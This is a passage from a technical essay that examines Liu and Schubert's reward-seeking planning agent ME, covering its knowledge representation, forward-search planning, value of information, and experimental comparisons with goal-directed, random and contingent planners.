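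ME can only ask an agent that it believes knows the answer, so it may first have to find out who can tell it about the juice. In the 2015 world, ME learns from the note at the company that guru can talk and knows whether the apple juice is drinkable and whether the pepperoni pizza is edible. ME then knows whom to ask, but not whether the juice is drinkable. If the note contained "guru knows that the juice is drinkable", ME could infer that the juice is drinkable without visiting guru, because one of its general rules is that whatever somebody knows is true.

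In one published run, ME reads the note at time 9, walks to the school and asks guru about the juice at time 15. It buys the juice at time 174 and drinks it at time 176. By then its thirst has risen to 6.5, so drinking has an action value of 4 × 6.5 = 26 points.

ME probably asked the question to earn the 5 points for asking, not to get the drink. To get the drink, it had to ask, walk to the plaza, buy the juice and drink it. That is four actions, and in these runs ME looked only three ahead. ME also asked guru about the pizza but then never bought it. The reward for curiosity led ME to collect facts before it could see a use for them, and one of them later proved valuable.

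### How knowledge closes a route

If the note hadn't mentioned the juice, ME could have stood next to guru, thirsty and unsure whether the juice was drinkable, and never asked, because it would have had no reason to believe that guru knew. The juice is the only drink in this world, so ME would have stayed thirsty for the whole run unless a user told it that the juice was drinkable. People in this position ask anyway, because asking takes little effort even if the other person doesn't know.

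An unknown precondition stops an action just as a false one does, so it wouldn't help if ME answered "unknown" instead of "no" when it checked whether guru knows. The restricted closed-world assumption therefore resolves only half of the complaint from 2009. ME can recognise that it doesn't know something and try to find out, but it can't act on something that only might be true. As future work, Liu and Schubert proposed that ME should consider actions with uncertain preconditions, especially if the reward for success is high and the risks are low. This would require degrees of belief, which ME doesn't have.

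In her defence, Liu listed a more generous assumption, that every animate agent knows the visible facts about the things around it. This gives ME few extra questions to ask, because it has to go to guru to ask anything, and once there it can see those facts for itself. To have more to ask, ME would need to assume that guru might know something ME can't see.

In the 2010 log, ME asks guru whether the note at home is readable, which is hard to explain under these rules. The paper lists ME as initially knowing only that guru can say whether the juice is drinkable, and no other subject guru is informed about. ME must have come to believe that guru also knew whether the note was readable, but the paper doesn't explain how.

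### Old facts and false ones

ME assumes that whatever was true stays true until it observes otherwise. It updates visible facts about a thing only when it returns to the place where the thing is, and hidden facts only when it does something to discover them again. If the piano at home broke while ME was out, ME would still believe that it was playable and would have to walk home to find out otherwise. ME couldn't ask guru, even if guru knew the piano had broken, because ME would believe that it already knew whether the piano was playable.

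Such errors are rare in ME's world, where the other agents and objects mostly stay in place. They matter more when several agents move at once. Liu and Schubert discuss a continual planner by Brenner and Nebel whose agents did better when they forgot some things, for example when they remembered only what they had learned in their last five steps. Liu and Schubert think this helped because the other agents would have moved, making older memories of their positions misleading.

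When a user gives ME a fact, the system checks it against the simulated world and rejects it if the two conflict, so false information from users never reaches ME. The published experiments therefore don't test how ME handles a user who lies or is mistaken. ME also has little need to judge its other informants in these experiments, because the note is accurate and guru knows the answers to ME's questions.

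The program's description suggests that, without this filter, ME could keep attempting an action that can't succeed. Suppose a user convinced ME that an undrinkable liquid was drinkable. ME might buy it and try to drink it. The simulation would not start the action, because it checks whether the liquid is really drinkable. ME would then plan again from the same beliefs, since drinkability is hidden from it and the published procedure doesn't treat a failed action as evidence against a precondition. If drinking still looked like the best choice, ME would try again, perhaps indefinitely. An agent that has to rely on what people tell it needs some way to doubt them, and ME's three truth values can't represent a statement that it believes but isn't sure of.

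### Local closed worlds

The designer decides in advance which absences ME counts as evidence by marking predicates as visible or hidden, and ME can't change these marks when it learns more. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a more flexible method for XII, a planner that controlled a software agent in the UNIX operating system. XII keeps one database of facts and another that records the subjects on which those facts are complete. It treats a missing statement as false if the second database covers it, and as unknown otherwise.

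When the agent lists all the files in a folder, for instance, it records that it knows the folder's complete contents. It can then conclude that any file not on the list isn't in the folder. If it also knows the length of every file and then compresses one, it no longer knows that file's length, so it withdraws its record that it knows every length. It still knows which files are in the folder. Adding a file of unknown length would also make its knowledge of lengths incomplete, but the agent could complete it again by measuring that one file.

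An agent can also use such records to decide when to stop searching. Golden and colleagues imagine an agent looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. If the airline has given it a complete list of flights and none is cheap enough, the agent has no reason to call travel agents. Without a record that the list is complete, it might call them all.

This method would help ME most with containers. If the contents of boxes are treated as hidden, ME can't conclude that a key isn't in a box, even after opening it and seeing everything inside. Liu and Schubert wanted to improve this by treating contents as hidden only while the lid is closed. The UNIX agent also attached expiry times to its beliefs, which partly solved the problem of old facts.

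Liu and Schubert write that they could have used local closed worlds but found their own rule simpler and good enough for their experiments. This seems a fair defence for a small world whose designers decide what ME can see, but it would be weaker for a robot, which can't tell at a glance that somebody is unable to fly or dance. The computation required need not rule out local closed worlds either. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, present a tractable method for reasoning with such assumptions. The method is sound and complete, meaning that it derives everything that follows and nothing else.

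### Why not Golog

Liu and Schubert also considered building ME on Golog, a programming language for agents that reason in the situation calculus. In this logic, each situation results from a sequence of actions. To find out whether something will be true after several actions, a Golog system can work backwards, turning the question step by step into one about the starting situation, and then try to prove the answer. ME instead keeps a list of facts for each state and updates it as it imagines each action.

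In 2010, Liu and Schubert said they made this choice for ease of use and efficient planning. In 2015, they added that theorem proving would have limited how complex their agents and worlds could be, and that Golog is geared towards goals supplied from outside rather than the pursuit of reward. The objection about goals applies less to some versions of Golog than to others. The example they cited in 2010 was a decision-theoretic version by Ferrein, Fritz and Lakemeyer, which they had listed in 2009 among systems that choose moves by the expected value of a sequence.

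The argument from complexity is more persuasive, because ME repeats its search after every action and has to check preconditions in each state it imagines. But Liu and Schubert don't report testing the same agent in Golog, so it's unclear how much computation their approach saves. They also gave up some expressive power. The situation calculus can represent the fact that the key is in one box or the other, whereas ME's list can only contain a statement, contain its negation, or omit both.

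## How the agent plans its next action

A planner with a fixed goal can work backwards. The University of Rochester's course notes, *Notes on Planning*, describe planners that identify which actions would achieve the goal, then what those actions require, and so on until they reach the present situation. ME can't plan this way because nobody has given it a goal. Instead, it searches forward and compares the rewards it would get from different sequences of actions. Whatever makes the best sequence worth following becomes its current goal.

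### What an operator contains

To imagine an action, ME needs a description of what the action requires and what it changes. These descriptions, called operators, follow a format introduced by STRIPS, a planner from around 1971, and since adopted by nearly all planning systems. The drink operator that Liu and Schubert published in 2010 has five parts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Parameters | ?h (ME's thirst), ?x (the drink), ?y (the place) |
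| Preconditions | ME is thirsty to degree ?h; ?h is above 0; ME is at ?y; ?x is at ?y; ?x is drinkable; ME knows whether ?x is drinkable; there is no adverse event |
| Effects | ME is thirsty to degree 0; ME is no longer thirsty to degree ?h |
| Time required | 1 step |
| Value | 50 |

The operator covers every possible drink. ME gets a particular action from it by searching its knowledge base for facts that fit the preconditions. If ME is at the plaza with a thirst of 2 and its knowledge base lists the juice there as drinkable, ?h becomes 2, ?x becomes the juice and ?y becomes the plaza.

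ME uses the operator's effects to update its model of the world when it simulates drinking. It has to remove the old thirst level as well as add the new one, or the model would contain thirst levels of both 2 and 0. The juice stays where it is, because the 2010 world has an endless supply. In the later version of the operator, from Liu and Schubert's preprint, ME must have the drink and loses it by drinking, so it has to buy another before it can drink again. The value in that version is a formula, 4 × ?h, which the program calculates once it has ME's thirst level.

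An effect can also call a procedure. For example, the operator for answering a yes-or-no question has the effect that the user knows the answer, which a Lisp function supplies by consulting ME's knowledge base. ME can therefore work out what it would tell a user, but it has no such way to work out what guru would tell it.

### The planning loop

Liu (2011), in *Gridworld Framework Manual*, explains how a designer sets up the search. In outline, the program does this:

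```
repeat forever:
    s = ME's current beliefs
    plan = best_plan(s, level 1)
    carry out the first action of the plan in the simulator
    observe the visible facts, update beliefs, draw inferences

best_plan(s, level):
    if level is beyond the depth limit:
        return an empty plan worth 0
    match operators' preconditions against s to find possible actions
    keep at most b actions, where b is the branching limit here
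    for each action a that remains:
        s' = s changed by a's effects, plus inferences
        total(a) = value of a
                   + value of the change from s to s'
                   + worth of best_plan(s', next level)
    return the action with the highest total
           and its best continuation
```

The value of a whole sequence is a plain sum. Let r(aᵢ, sᵢ₋₁) be the value of the i-th action in the state where ME begins it, and let u(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) be the points for the resulting change of state. A sequence of n actions that starts in state s₀ is then worth

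V(a₁, …, aₙ) = Σᵢ [r(aᵢ, sᵢ₋₁) + u(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)]

ME finds the best sequence by working back from the far end of its search. With d actions left to plan, the most it can expect from state s is

B_d(s) = maxₐ [r(a, s) + u(s, s′) + B_d₋₁(s′)], with B₀(s) = 0

where s′ is the state that ME expects action a to produce. Liu and Schubert mention no discounting, so a point five actions away counts as much as a point now. The search also counts actions, not time. A sleep that lasts 38 time steps uses up one level of it, just as a one-step drink does.

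The branching limit keeps the search small but can exclude a good plan. The papers don't explain how ME ranks the possible actions before it has examined what could follow them. If it ranks them by their immediate reward, it may discard a tiring walk without considering the rewards at the destination.

ME carries out only the first action of its chosen plan, then searches again from wherever it ends up, without committing to the rest of the plan. This repeats a lot of computation, but it lets ME take into account anything new it may see after an action. If an action goes wrong, ME plans from the situation it is now in. When several plans tie for best, it picks one at random.

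### Sleep and the fire

ME searches with its own model of each action, while the simulator uses a separate version to determine what happens. For example, under ME's sleep operator in Liu's manual, ME can sleep if it is at home, has a fatigue of at least 0.5, is more tired than hungry and there is no fire. The operator predicts that ME will wake fully rested after four time steps for each level of fatigue, with its hunger up by 2 levels.

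The simulator moves one step at a time. As printed, each step of sleep removes half a level of fatigue and adds half a level of hunger, and sleep ends when ME is rested or a fire breaks out. In the experiments, a fire has a 5% chance of starting at any step without rain.

Suppose ME goes to bed with a fatigue of 4. It expects to sleep for 16 steps, but if nothing disturbs it, it wakes after 8 with its hunger up by 4. If a fire breaks out after 3 steps, it wakes with a fatigue of 2.5 and its hunger up by 1.5. It can't go back to bed while the fire burns, so it plans something else.

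ME's plan included none of this, because its model represents only whether there is a fire when ME lies down, not the chance that one starts later. ME plans as though every sleep will run to the end, and relies on planning again when one doesn't.

Keeping the two versions apart also ensures that the agent's incomplete knowledge affects how it plans. If ME searched by running the simulator, it could find out whether the juice was drinkable by simulating a sip, and would never need to ask guru.

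The separation can give ME extra reward for the same amount of rest. According to Liu, the program credits ME with the value that its model gives the action, plus the value of the state it actually reaches. In the manual, a sleep is worth twice ME's fatigue when it lies down, so an unbroken sleep from a fatigue of 4 has an action value of 8. If a fire wakes ME halfway and it goes back to bed later with a fatigue of 2, it gets 8 points for the first sleep and 4 for the second, although it has rested no more. ME can't start fires, so it can't cause these interruptions to get the extra points.

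### A question that leads to a drink

The 2010 world is harder to search because ME has to get past a question to reach the best thing in it. ME starts at home with a hunger of 4, a thirst of 2 and no fatigue, and has to visit guru at Grove before it can drink the juice at the plaza. The 58 points for this trip add up as follows.

| Action | Action value | Change of state | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
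| Walk to Grove | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Ask guru about the juice | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Walk home | 2 | −1 | 6 |
| Walk to the plaza | 1 | −1 | 6 |
| Drink | 50 | +2 | 58 |

Liu and Schubert report 61 points for a run with the same five actions, but the printed values account for only 58. Both totals are far above the 12 points ME would get for eating the pizza immediately. However, ME earns only 6 points from the first three actions of the plan, so a search that looked only three actions ahead would rank eating the pizza higher.

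ME looked five actions ahead in these experiments, just far enough to reach the drink. Whether its plan could include drinking depends on what the search assumes about guru's answer. If ME imagines asking guru and adds "the juice is drinkable" to its imagined beliefs, it can plan to drink, and the plan is worth 58. If it adds only "ME knows whether the juice is drinkable", one precondition of drinking is still missing, and the plan ends with a pointless walk to the plaza. The papers don't print the ask operator, so it is unclear which belief the search adds.

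In the published run, ME ate first. Liu and Schubert don't say why, but the choice makes sense if the search couldn't extend past the question. The manual's sleep operator doesn't let ME sleep while it is hungrier than it is tired, so it has to eat before it can sleep. Without the drink, it can earn at most about 21 points in five actions, for example by eating, walking somewhere, walking back, sleeping and eating again. ME took the first four of these actions in that order.

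The search apparently did not assume a favourable answer. If it had, ME should have chosen the trip to Grove at the start, and again straight after the meal, when all five actions still fitted within the search. Both times ME did something else. The design of the goal-directed version also suggests this. To make ME pursue only the juice, Liu and Schubert kept the 3 points for asking and added a reward for gaining knowledge, which would hardly have been necessary if the search already counted the 50 points for drinking.

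However, Liu and Schubert write that ME may walk to Grove because it foresees asking whether the note is readable, going home and reading it. That plan only works if ME imagines a "yes". If it does, the branching limit could explain why ME overlooked the drink, since ME kept only three actions at each level and the walk to the plaza earns nothing by itself at that point. The published values also don't explain every move. After the meal, the 3 points for asking should have made Grove better than the plaza by one point over five actions, even without the drink, but ME went to the plaza.

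After the answer, ME walked home, slept, ate, walked to the plaza and drank. These five actions add up to 64 points, compared with 58 for going straight to the plaza to drink and then home to sleep. With the question answered, the search could include the nap and the meal before the drink and still reach the drink.

### What an answer is worth

A planner that allowed for both answers, rather than assuming a "yes", could form a conditional plan: walk to Grove, ask and walk home, then go to the plaza if the juice is drinkable, and otherwise eat and sleep. It could also calculate the value of information, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it chooses its later actions after hearing the answer, minus the best total it can expect without the answer. An answer that couldn't change what the agent does next has no value by this measure.

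ME's numbers show how this works. Leave out the 3 points for asking, so that only the answer counts, and let p be the probability that guru says "yes". The conditional plan earns 55 points after a "yes" and 18 after a "no", and the best plan that ignores the juice earns 21. The expected gain from going to ask is

55p + 18(1 − p) − 21 = 37p − 3

ME should therefore ask when the chance of a "yes" is above 3/37, or about 8%. At even odds, the trip is worth 15.5 points more on average than staying with pizza and sleep.

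ME can't make this calculation. It has no probabilities, and Liu and Schubert list alternative outcomes and conditional plans among the extensions they would like to add. ME's reward for asking partly substitutes for the calculation. In this example, the detour loses ME 3 points if the answer is "no", but asking earns it 3, so it loses nothing by going to find out. The two amounts match by coincidence, but the example shows how a small reward for asking can offset the points lost on a detour.

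The bonus is the same for every question, though. ME gets 3 points whether it asks about a 50-point drink or a 5-point note. If the only informant were three walks away, the bonus might not make up for the walking, even when the answer would lead to a large reward. When informants are close by, ME will ask questions whose answers can't affect what it does. A designer could raise the bonus for important questions, but would first need to know which ones are important, and determining that is the purpose of a value-of-information calculation.

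A search that always assumed a favorable answer would make a different mistake, valuing the trip to Grove at 58 points even if the juice were almost certainly undrinkable. Because ME plans again after each action, the mistake would usually cause only a wasted walk. It would do more harm in a world where the agent had to give something up before it could ask.

### Rewards beyond the horizon

ME assigns zero value to everything after its last planned action, whatever it assumes about questions. Like other fixed-depth searches, it therefore has a horizon problem. It can miss a large reward one action beyond the end of its plan, and it can accept a small reward that leads to penalties after the plan ends.

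A run in Liu's thesis slides may contain an example. After three swimming lessons at the gym, ME has a fatigue of 10.5. It walks to the school, back to the gym and to the school again before it goes home. In the 2015 article, a walk is worth 5 minus ME's fatigue, so the first walk earns −5.5 and the second −6. After these two walks, ME is back at the gym and has lost 11.5 points, not counting the extra fatigue.

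By this time ME was also very hungry. When it cooked and ate a few actions later, its hunger was 21, which made cooking worth 7 × 21 = 147 points and eating worth 4 × 21 = 84. But from the gym, ME had to walk to the school, walk to the plaza, buy ingredients and walk home before it could cook. Cooking was at least five actions away, and ME looked only three ahead. Under the operator as printed, it also couldn't go home to sleep, because it was hungrier than it was tired. The plans it could consider consisted mostly of unpleasant walking.

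The short horizon plausibly explains part of this episode, but not all of it. The published map also shows a road from the school to the plaza, so ME could have bought the ingredients with its third action. The purchase was worth 5 points, which gives that plan an action value of −5.5 − 6 + 5 = −6.5, compared with −18 for three walks between gym and school. Even a three-action search should have preferred it, unless the branching limit removed it or the program counted something that the papers don't list.

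Once ME had bought the ingredients, the walk home, the cooking and the meal all lay within three actions, and it did them one after another. The points for buying had helped it get that far by rewarding a step towards a meal still beyond the reach of its search, much as the points for asking rewarded a step towards a drink. Liu and Schubert explain that they had to reward intermediate steps when they set ME the goal of eating pasta it had cooked itself, because searching for a distant goal without such guidance is impractical in complicated domains.

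Looking further ahead would be the more direct remedy, but each extra level multiplies the work. With a branching limit of b and a depth of d, the search may have to build b + b² + … + bᵈ imagined states before each action. These are the totals for the settings in the published experiments.

| Experiment | Branching limit at each level | States per search |
|---|---|---|
| ME in 2010 | 3 at each of 5 levels | 363 |
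| ME in 2015 | 5, then 4, then 3 | 85 |
| Towers of Hanoi, 3 disks | 3 at each of 4 levels | 120 |
| Towers of Hanoi, 4 disks | 3 at each of 8 levels | 9,840 |

The 2015 version of ME would have needed a sixth level to foresee the pasta dinner from the gym. With a limit of 3 at each additional level, its search would have grown from 85 states to 2,425. Liu and Schubert found that three to five levels usually gave a good balance between speed and behaviour. Including alternative answers or outcomes would widen the tree further, because each uncertain action would split into several branches.

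The search repeats much of its work, because it goes through 9,840 states while the four-disk puzzle has only 81 arrangements. The course notes' advice to avoid entering a state twice would be too strict for a reward-seeker, since returning to an earlier state can be part of a good plan. ME could instead store the best total for each combination of state and number of actions left, and look it up when that combination recurs. In the puzzle this would mean at most 81 × 8 = 648 stored totals. Liu and Schubert acknowledge that avoiding duplicates would have made solving the puzzle faster, but they aimed to show that the framework could solve it at all.

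### Planners that get their operators from language models

Somebody has to write the operators before the agent can plan. Liu and Schubert wrote ME's by hand, in a syntax they describe as essentially that of PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, the standard format for such descriptions. More recent systems use a language model for part of the writing. Cao, Men and colleagues (2025) survey this work, along with many other ways of planning with language models, in *Large Language Models for Planning*.

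In a system called LLM+P, a language model translates a problem description from ordinary language into a PDDL file. A classical planner searches for a solution, and the language model translates the result back. One study in the survey found that the language models it tested were much better at translating goals into PDDL than at planning, though newer models may do better at both.

LLM-DP is closer to ME's loop. Its language model translates an instruction into a PDDL goal, a symbolic planner finds the actions, and the system monitors the state of the world so that it can adapt to changes. Cao and colleagues distinguish closed-loop planning like this, in which each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far, from open-loop planning, in which the agent chooses the whole sequence of actions at the start. ME's planning is also closed-loop.

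The translation is the weak point, because a symbolic planner uses its operators exactly as written, and a small mistake in them can make the whole plan fail. If a language model left out the precondition that a drink must be drinkable, the planner would let the agent drink anything it found. Researchers have tried several ways to catch such mistakes. Guan and colleagues use validation tools and human experts to correct the PDDL before it reaches the planner. Mahdavi and colleagues generate several versions and choose between them by exploring what each one allows. In the LLM-Modulo framework, the language model proposes a plan and external verifiers check it. A related system has the model try again when a check fails.

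PDDLEGO, like ME, has to handle plans that depend on facts the agent doesn't have yet. When its PDDL file contains too little information to reach the final goal, it plans for a sub-goal that lets the agent explore, then uses what the agent finds to improve the file. ME's points for asking and reading also encourage exploration, but PDDLEGO explores because a particular goal is out of reach, so its exploration has a clearer purpose.

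These systems automate the part of the work that Liu and Schubert did by hand, but they mostly still take their goals from the user. Cao and colleagues define a planning problem by its states, actions, transitions, starting state and goal states, and the goal states must match what the user wants. A language model could write a drink operator for ME, including its preconditions and effects. But the description of drinking doesn't determine the 50 in the last line, which is how much a drink is worth to ME.

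## What the experiments with ME measured

Liu and Schubert score ME by its net utility, the total reward minus penalties over a run. They mainly compare it with a version that pursues only one goal.

In the 2009 experiment, ME starts at home, hungry and thirsty, next to apple juice that it knows it can drink. There is a pizza at the plaza, but ME has to ask guru at the grove whether it is edible. The single-goal version tries only to eat the pizza. It walks to guru, asks, and walks back through home to the plaza, where it eats. The reward-seeking version does the same, but drinks the juice before it leaves. It scored 80.5 points and the single-goal version scored 66.5, a difference that Liu and Schubert attribute to the drink. They ran each version once, for 18 time steps. The single-goal version had no reason to drink, so this result follows almost directly from the test's setup.

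The later experiments were longer and had more runs. Liu and Schubert made drinking the juice the only goal in 2010, and in their 2015 article the goal was to eat pasta that ME had cooked. They don't give scores per action, so the last two rows of the table show their totals divided by the number of actions.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking runs | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Actions per reward-seeking run | 6 | 20 | 40 |
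| Average score | 80.5 | 181.30 | 1260.85 |
| Range | – | 101.0 to 217.75 | 1204.5 to 1389.0 |
| Actions in the single-goal run | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Single-goal score | 66.5 | 61.0 | 193 on average |
| Reward-seeking score per action | 13.4 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Single-goal score per action | 13.3 | 12.2 | 13.8 |

### Runs of different lengths

In 2010, the single-goal agent stopped after five actions, while the reward-seeker took 20. The single-goal agent earned about a third more per action. It also earned more per step of simulated time, collecting its 61 points in 13 steps (4.7 per step), while the reward-seeking run that Liu and Schubert logged in full collected 191 points in 60 steps (3.2 per step).

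Whether the totals are a fair comparison depends on what the single-goal agent does after its drink. If it stands still for another 15 actions, its total stays at 61 and the reward-seeker is clearly better off. If somebody gives it a new goal, it will earn more, though probably not at the same rate. The drink was by far the most valuable thing in that world, and ME could earn those points only once because its thirst doesn't rise during the logged run. Liu and Schubert don't report a run with a second goal.

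Judging from the logs, the two agents also seem to have started in slightly different worlds. The reward-seeker has a thirst of 2 when it drinks, while the single-goal agent has a thirst of 4 and takes three time steps instead of two to walk to the plaza. By the published values, these differences give the single-goal agent about 1.5 extra points, too few to affect the comparison.

The 2015 result still holds after correcting for length. Liu and Schubert describe the route to the pasta as 14 to 25 steps long, and Liu gives its length as "14 actions or 25 steps" in her thesis slides. Both numbers probably describe the same run. The dinner takes five walks, five cooking lessons, a shift at work, a purchase, the cooking and the meal, which makes 14 actions. ME's log lists every action of more than one time step twice, at its start and its end, which would give 25 entries. The single-goal agent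 scores far below 31.5 points per action whether its total is divided by 14 or by 25.

However, a longer run also makes the later actions worth more. The slides contain a full log of one 40-action run, apparently the one for which Liu and Schubert report 1288 points. By the published action values, its first 14 actions earned 104 points, or 7.4 each, and the other 26 earned 429.5, or 16.5 each. Most of the total came from cooking, eating, sleeping and drinking, whose values rise with ME's needs. If an agent stops after 14 actions, its needs have less time to grow. To remove this effect, Liu and Schubert would have had to stop both agents at the same point or let both continue.

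The published action values for this run add up to 533.5 points, less than half of the reported score. Changes of state seem too small to explain the gap, which resembles the one in the 2010 log. The ranking of the agents may well be right, but nobody could reproduce the size of the difference between them from the published rules.

### The "deluded" agent

To make ME pursue only pasta, Liu and Schubert had to change the rewards it uses in planning. They assigned 50 points each to eating, cooking, buying, working and taking cooking lessons, and zero to all other actions. They also rewarded ME for gaining cooking knowledge, money, ingredients and pasta, for consuming the food and for becoming less hungry. They penalized increases in hunger and ignored all other changes, including those in fatigue.

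They then scored the agent's behaviour with the original rewards. They call the agent "deluded" because it acts as if one thing were far more rewarding than everything it gives up, which isn't true under those rewards. In 2010 they used the same method and calculated the score by hand.

The scoring favours the undistorted agent. An agent that tries to maximize a score should usually do better on it than one that tries to maximize something else, although a short search can still make it choose badly. The result reverses when the agents are compared by how soon they eat or drink. The single-goal agent eats its own pasta on its 14th action, while the reward-seeker in the logged run does so on its 28th. In 2010, the single-goal agent drank the juice on its fifth action and the reward-seeker on its eleventh.

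Liu and Schubert could reply that this is their point, since an agent that cares about many things shouldn't hurry towards one of them. I think a better objection is that they chose a weak opponent. They attribute the low single-goal score partly to hunger and fatigue, but the deluded agent ignores fatigue altogether, which a goal-directed planner need not do. A planner that had to end with a plate of pasta, but counted every point lost on the way, might have slept before walking to the plaza. It would have been harder to beat, though it would still have missed rewards unrelated to its goal.

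### Random action and self-awareness

The 2015 experiments include a third agent, which picks at random from the actions open to it. It averaged −627.65 points over ten runs of 40 actions, with scores from −1465.0 to −56.0. Even its best run scored far below the reward-seeker's worst. Much of the loss probably comes from the reward rule, under which ME loses points for walking while tired. An agent that keeps walking without going home to sleep therefore loses more on each trip.

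Liu and Schubert interpret this as the result of giving up self-awareness. They reason that much of ME's self-awareness consists of knowing its own situation, knowing what its actions require and change, and anticipating where they will lead. But the random agent keeps a good deal of this, since it still has to check facts about itself, such as where it is and how tired it is, to determine which actions are open to it. It just has no means of preferring one action to another. Its score shows that choosing by reward is better than choosing at random, which Liu and Schubert admit is unlikely to surprise the reader. They correctly add that random behaviour could do as well as any other in some imaginable worlds.

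In 2009, Liu and Schubert proposed tests that would have isolated self-knowledge better. In one, ME's descriptions of its actions would no longer mention ME, so it could attempt an action without knowing that the action had requirements it didn't meet. In another, ME would lose only its knowledge of what it knows. It would then have no reason to check whether food was edible before eating it, and eating something inedible would bring either no reward or a penalty. They expected ME to do worse in both tests, but neither their 2010 paper nor their 2015 article reports the results.

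They also wanted to compare ME with a "purely opportunistic" agent and with the highest score anyone could achieve in the same world. The comparison with the opportunistic agent matters most for their claim about planning. That agent would have the same rewards, self-knowledge and inferences as ME, but it would look only one action ahead and choose whatever gave the highest immediate reward, such as eating when hungry or sleeping when tired. It might do quite well, because so many of ME's activities are rewarding in themselves. This test should have been easy to run by shortening ME's search, but the published experiments don't include it, so they don't show how much of ME's advantage comes from planning several actions ahead.

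Nor do they put a number on ME's helpfulness. No user asks ME anything in the published logs of the scored runs.

### Puzzles with a built-in sense of progress

Liu and Schubert also tested whether an agent built to collect reward could solve problems designed for goal-directed planners. In the Towers of Hanoi, their agent always found the shortest solution. It took 7 moves and an average of 0.31 seconds with three disks, and 15 moves and 55.35 seconds with four, over 20 runs each. Solving the puzzle with the fourth disk took about 180 times as long, mostly because the agent had to search twice as deep.

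In Logistics, trucks and an aeroplane have to deliver parcels within and between cities. The agent solved five problems, which needed 3, 6, 9, 10 and 13 steps, in under 0.4 seconds each. It looked only two actions ahead, which was enough because Liu and Schubert had built an estimate of the number of steps remaining into its rewards. The agent lost points in proportion to this estimate, and lost more for any action that didn't reduce it.

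Other planners use such estimates too, and Liu and Schubert say they weren't trying to match the fastest of them. The experiments support their claim that the framework is flexible enough to represent and solve these problems. But the designer supplied much of the foresight by deciding what counted as progress. The agent had less help in two further tests.

### Counting a plan and counting a trip

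In Colorballs, an agent must carry coloured balls to target squares without knowing at first where the balls are or what colour they have. A contingent planner deals with this by building a plan with a branch for every possible observation. Albore, Palacios and Geffner explain in *Fast and Informed Action Selection for Planning with Sensing* that such a plan can grow exponentially with the number of observations. Ten yes-or-no observations in a row, with separate instructions after each answer, lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches.

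Liu and Schubert compared their framework with three contingent planners. The most successful was CLG (Closed-Loop Greedy), built by Albore and his colleagues. The figures below for CLG are for complete plans, while those for ME's framework are averages over 50 single deliveries.

| Problem | CLG, complete plan | ME's framework, one delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid, 1 ball | 295 actions, 0.35 s | 22.18 actions, 6.31 s |
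| 4 × 4 grid, 2 balls | 20,050 actions, 18.83 s | 36.14 actions, 8.70 s |
| 4 × 4 grid, 3 balls | 1,136,920 actions, 1,537.99 s | 45.14 actions, 11.72 s |
| 10 × 10 grid, 1 ball | 4,445 actions, 415.73 s | 246.94 actions, 313.89 s |
| 10 × 10 grid, 2 balls | No plan after 45 minutes | 484.64 actions, 696.27 s |

The action counts measure different things. CLG's 1,136,920 actions are the total over all branches of its plan, and an agent following the plan would carry out only the actions on one branch. Albore and colleagues warn that these totals don't measure the quality of a plan. The times also cover different tasks. In the 10 × 10 grid with one ball, CLG took 416 seconds to plan for every place and colour the ball might have, while ME's framework took 314 seconds to deliver one ball once.

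The table shows that an agent can solve problems for which constructing a complete plan is impractical. This ability isn't unique to ME's framework, because CLG can also choose its actions as it goes. Albore, Palacios and Geffner tested CLG this way on a 9 × 9 grid in *A Translation-based Approach to Contingent Planning*, and Liu and Schubert ran their framework on the same problems.

| Balls | CLG: actions | ME's framework: actions | CLG: translation + search | ME's framework: time |
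|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 | 168.5 | 20.9 + 1.2 s | 150.3 s |
| 2 | 57.1 | 239.1 | 56.4 + 4.8 s | 281.4 s |
| 3 | 76.3 | 333.6 | 113.7 + 46.3 s | 345.3 s |

Here both columns of actions count single executions, and ME's framework needs four to five times as many as CLG. The real gap may be larger, because CLG's version of the problem counts looking for a ball as an action, while Liu and Schubert's agent has no separate action for looking.

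CLG translates the problem into one about what the agent knows. It then uses a simplified version to estimate how much work remains before the goal, and picks actions that reduce the estimate. Liu and Schubert's agent had no such estimate. It searched three actions ahead, and when that search reached no ball or target, it had no basis for choosing a direction.

Liu and Schubert acknowledge that their agent meandered and kept returning to the same states. They point out that their framework needs no translation and that its problem files are under 16 kilobytes, compared with 16.5 to 51.4 megabytes for CLG's translations. They also repeat that revisiting states is often good for a reward-seeker, but this is a weak defence of an agent that is supposed to be delivering balls, even if wandering earned it some reward. They set the reward for each walk equal to the agent's "degree of happiness",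 a number they don't report.

### Agents in each other's way

The last test puts several agents on one grid. Each must reach its own destination, some squares are blocked, and no two agents can occupy the same square. An agent knows where its destination is but sees only whether the neighbouring squares are free. Brenner and Nebel, who devised the problem, counted a run as successful if every agent arrived within ten minutes. Agents that could see only neighbouring squares succeeded 37% to 62% as often as agents that could see the whole grid.

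Liu and Schubert report averages over 50 runs for each of 22 settings. With four agents and 10 blocked squares on a 6 × 6 grid, a run took on average 15.63 seconds and 70.86 actions. With seven agents and 15 blocked squares on a 10 × 10 grid, it took 491.94 seconds and 498.02 actions. They call the results "surprisingly good" because the average times are under ten minutes and Brenner and Nebel's planning method is much more sophisticated.

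Liu and Schubert discarded every run in which an agent became trapped by blocked squares and other agents, so their averages leave out these failures. They don't say how many there were. Brenner and Nebel's percentages include failed runs. Some of Liu and Schubert's completed runs would also have failed under the ten-minute rule, since the slowest run took longer than that in 16 of the 22 settings. Liu and Schubert tried to obtain Brenner and Nebel's absolute success rates but couldn't, so neither set of figures shows which method is better.

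The agents planned little, even in the simplest setting. A single agent on a 10 × 10 grid with five blocked squares took 47.56 actions on average to reach its destination, although two random squares on such a grid are fewer than seven moves apart on average, ignoring detours. The agent knew its destination, but it earned 10 points for arriving and nothing for getting closer, and it looked only four actions ahead. It therefore had no reason to prefer any direction until it happened to come within four moves of the destination.

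## Selecting and dropping explicit goals

ME keeps a goal only until its next search, one action later. In many other agents, goals are objects that the program stores, compares, adopts and eventually finishes or drops.

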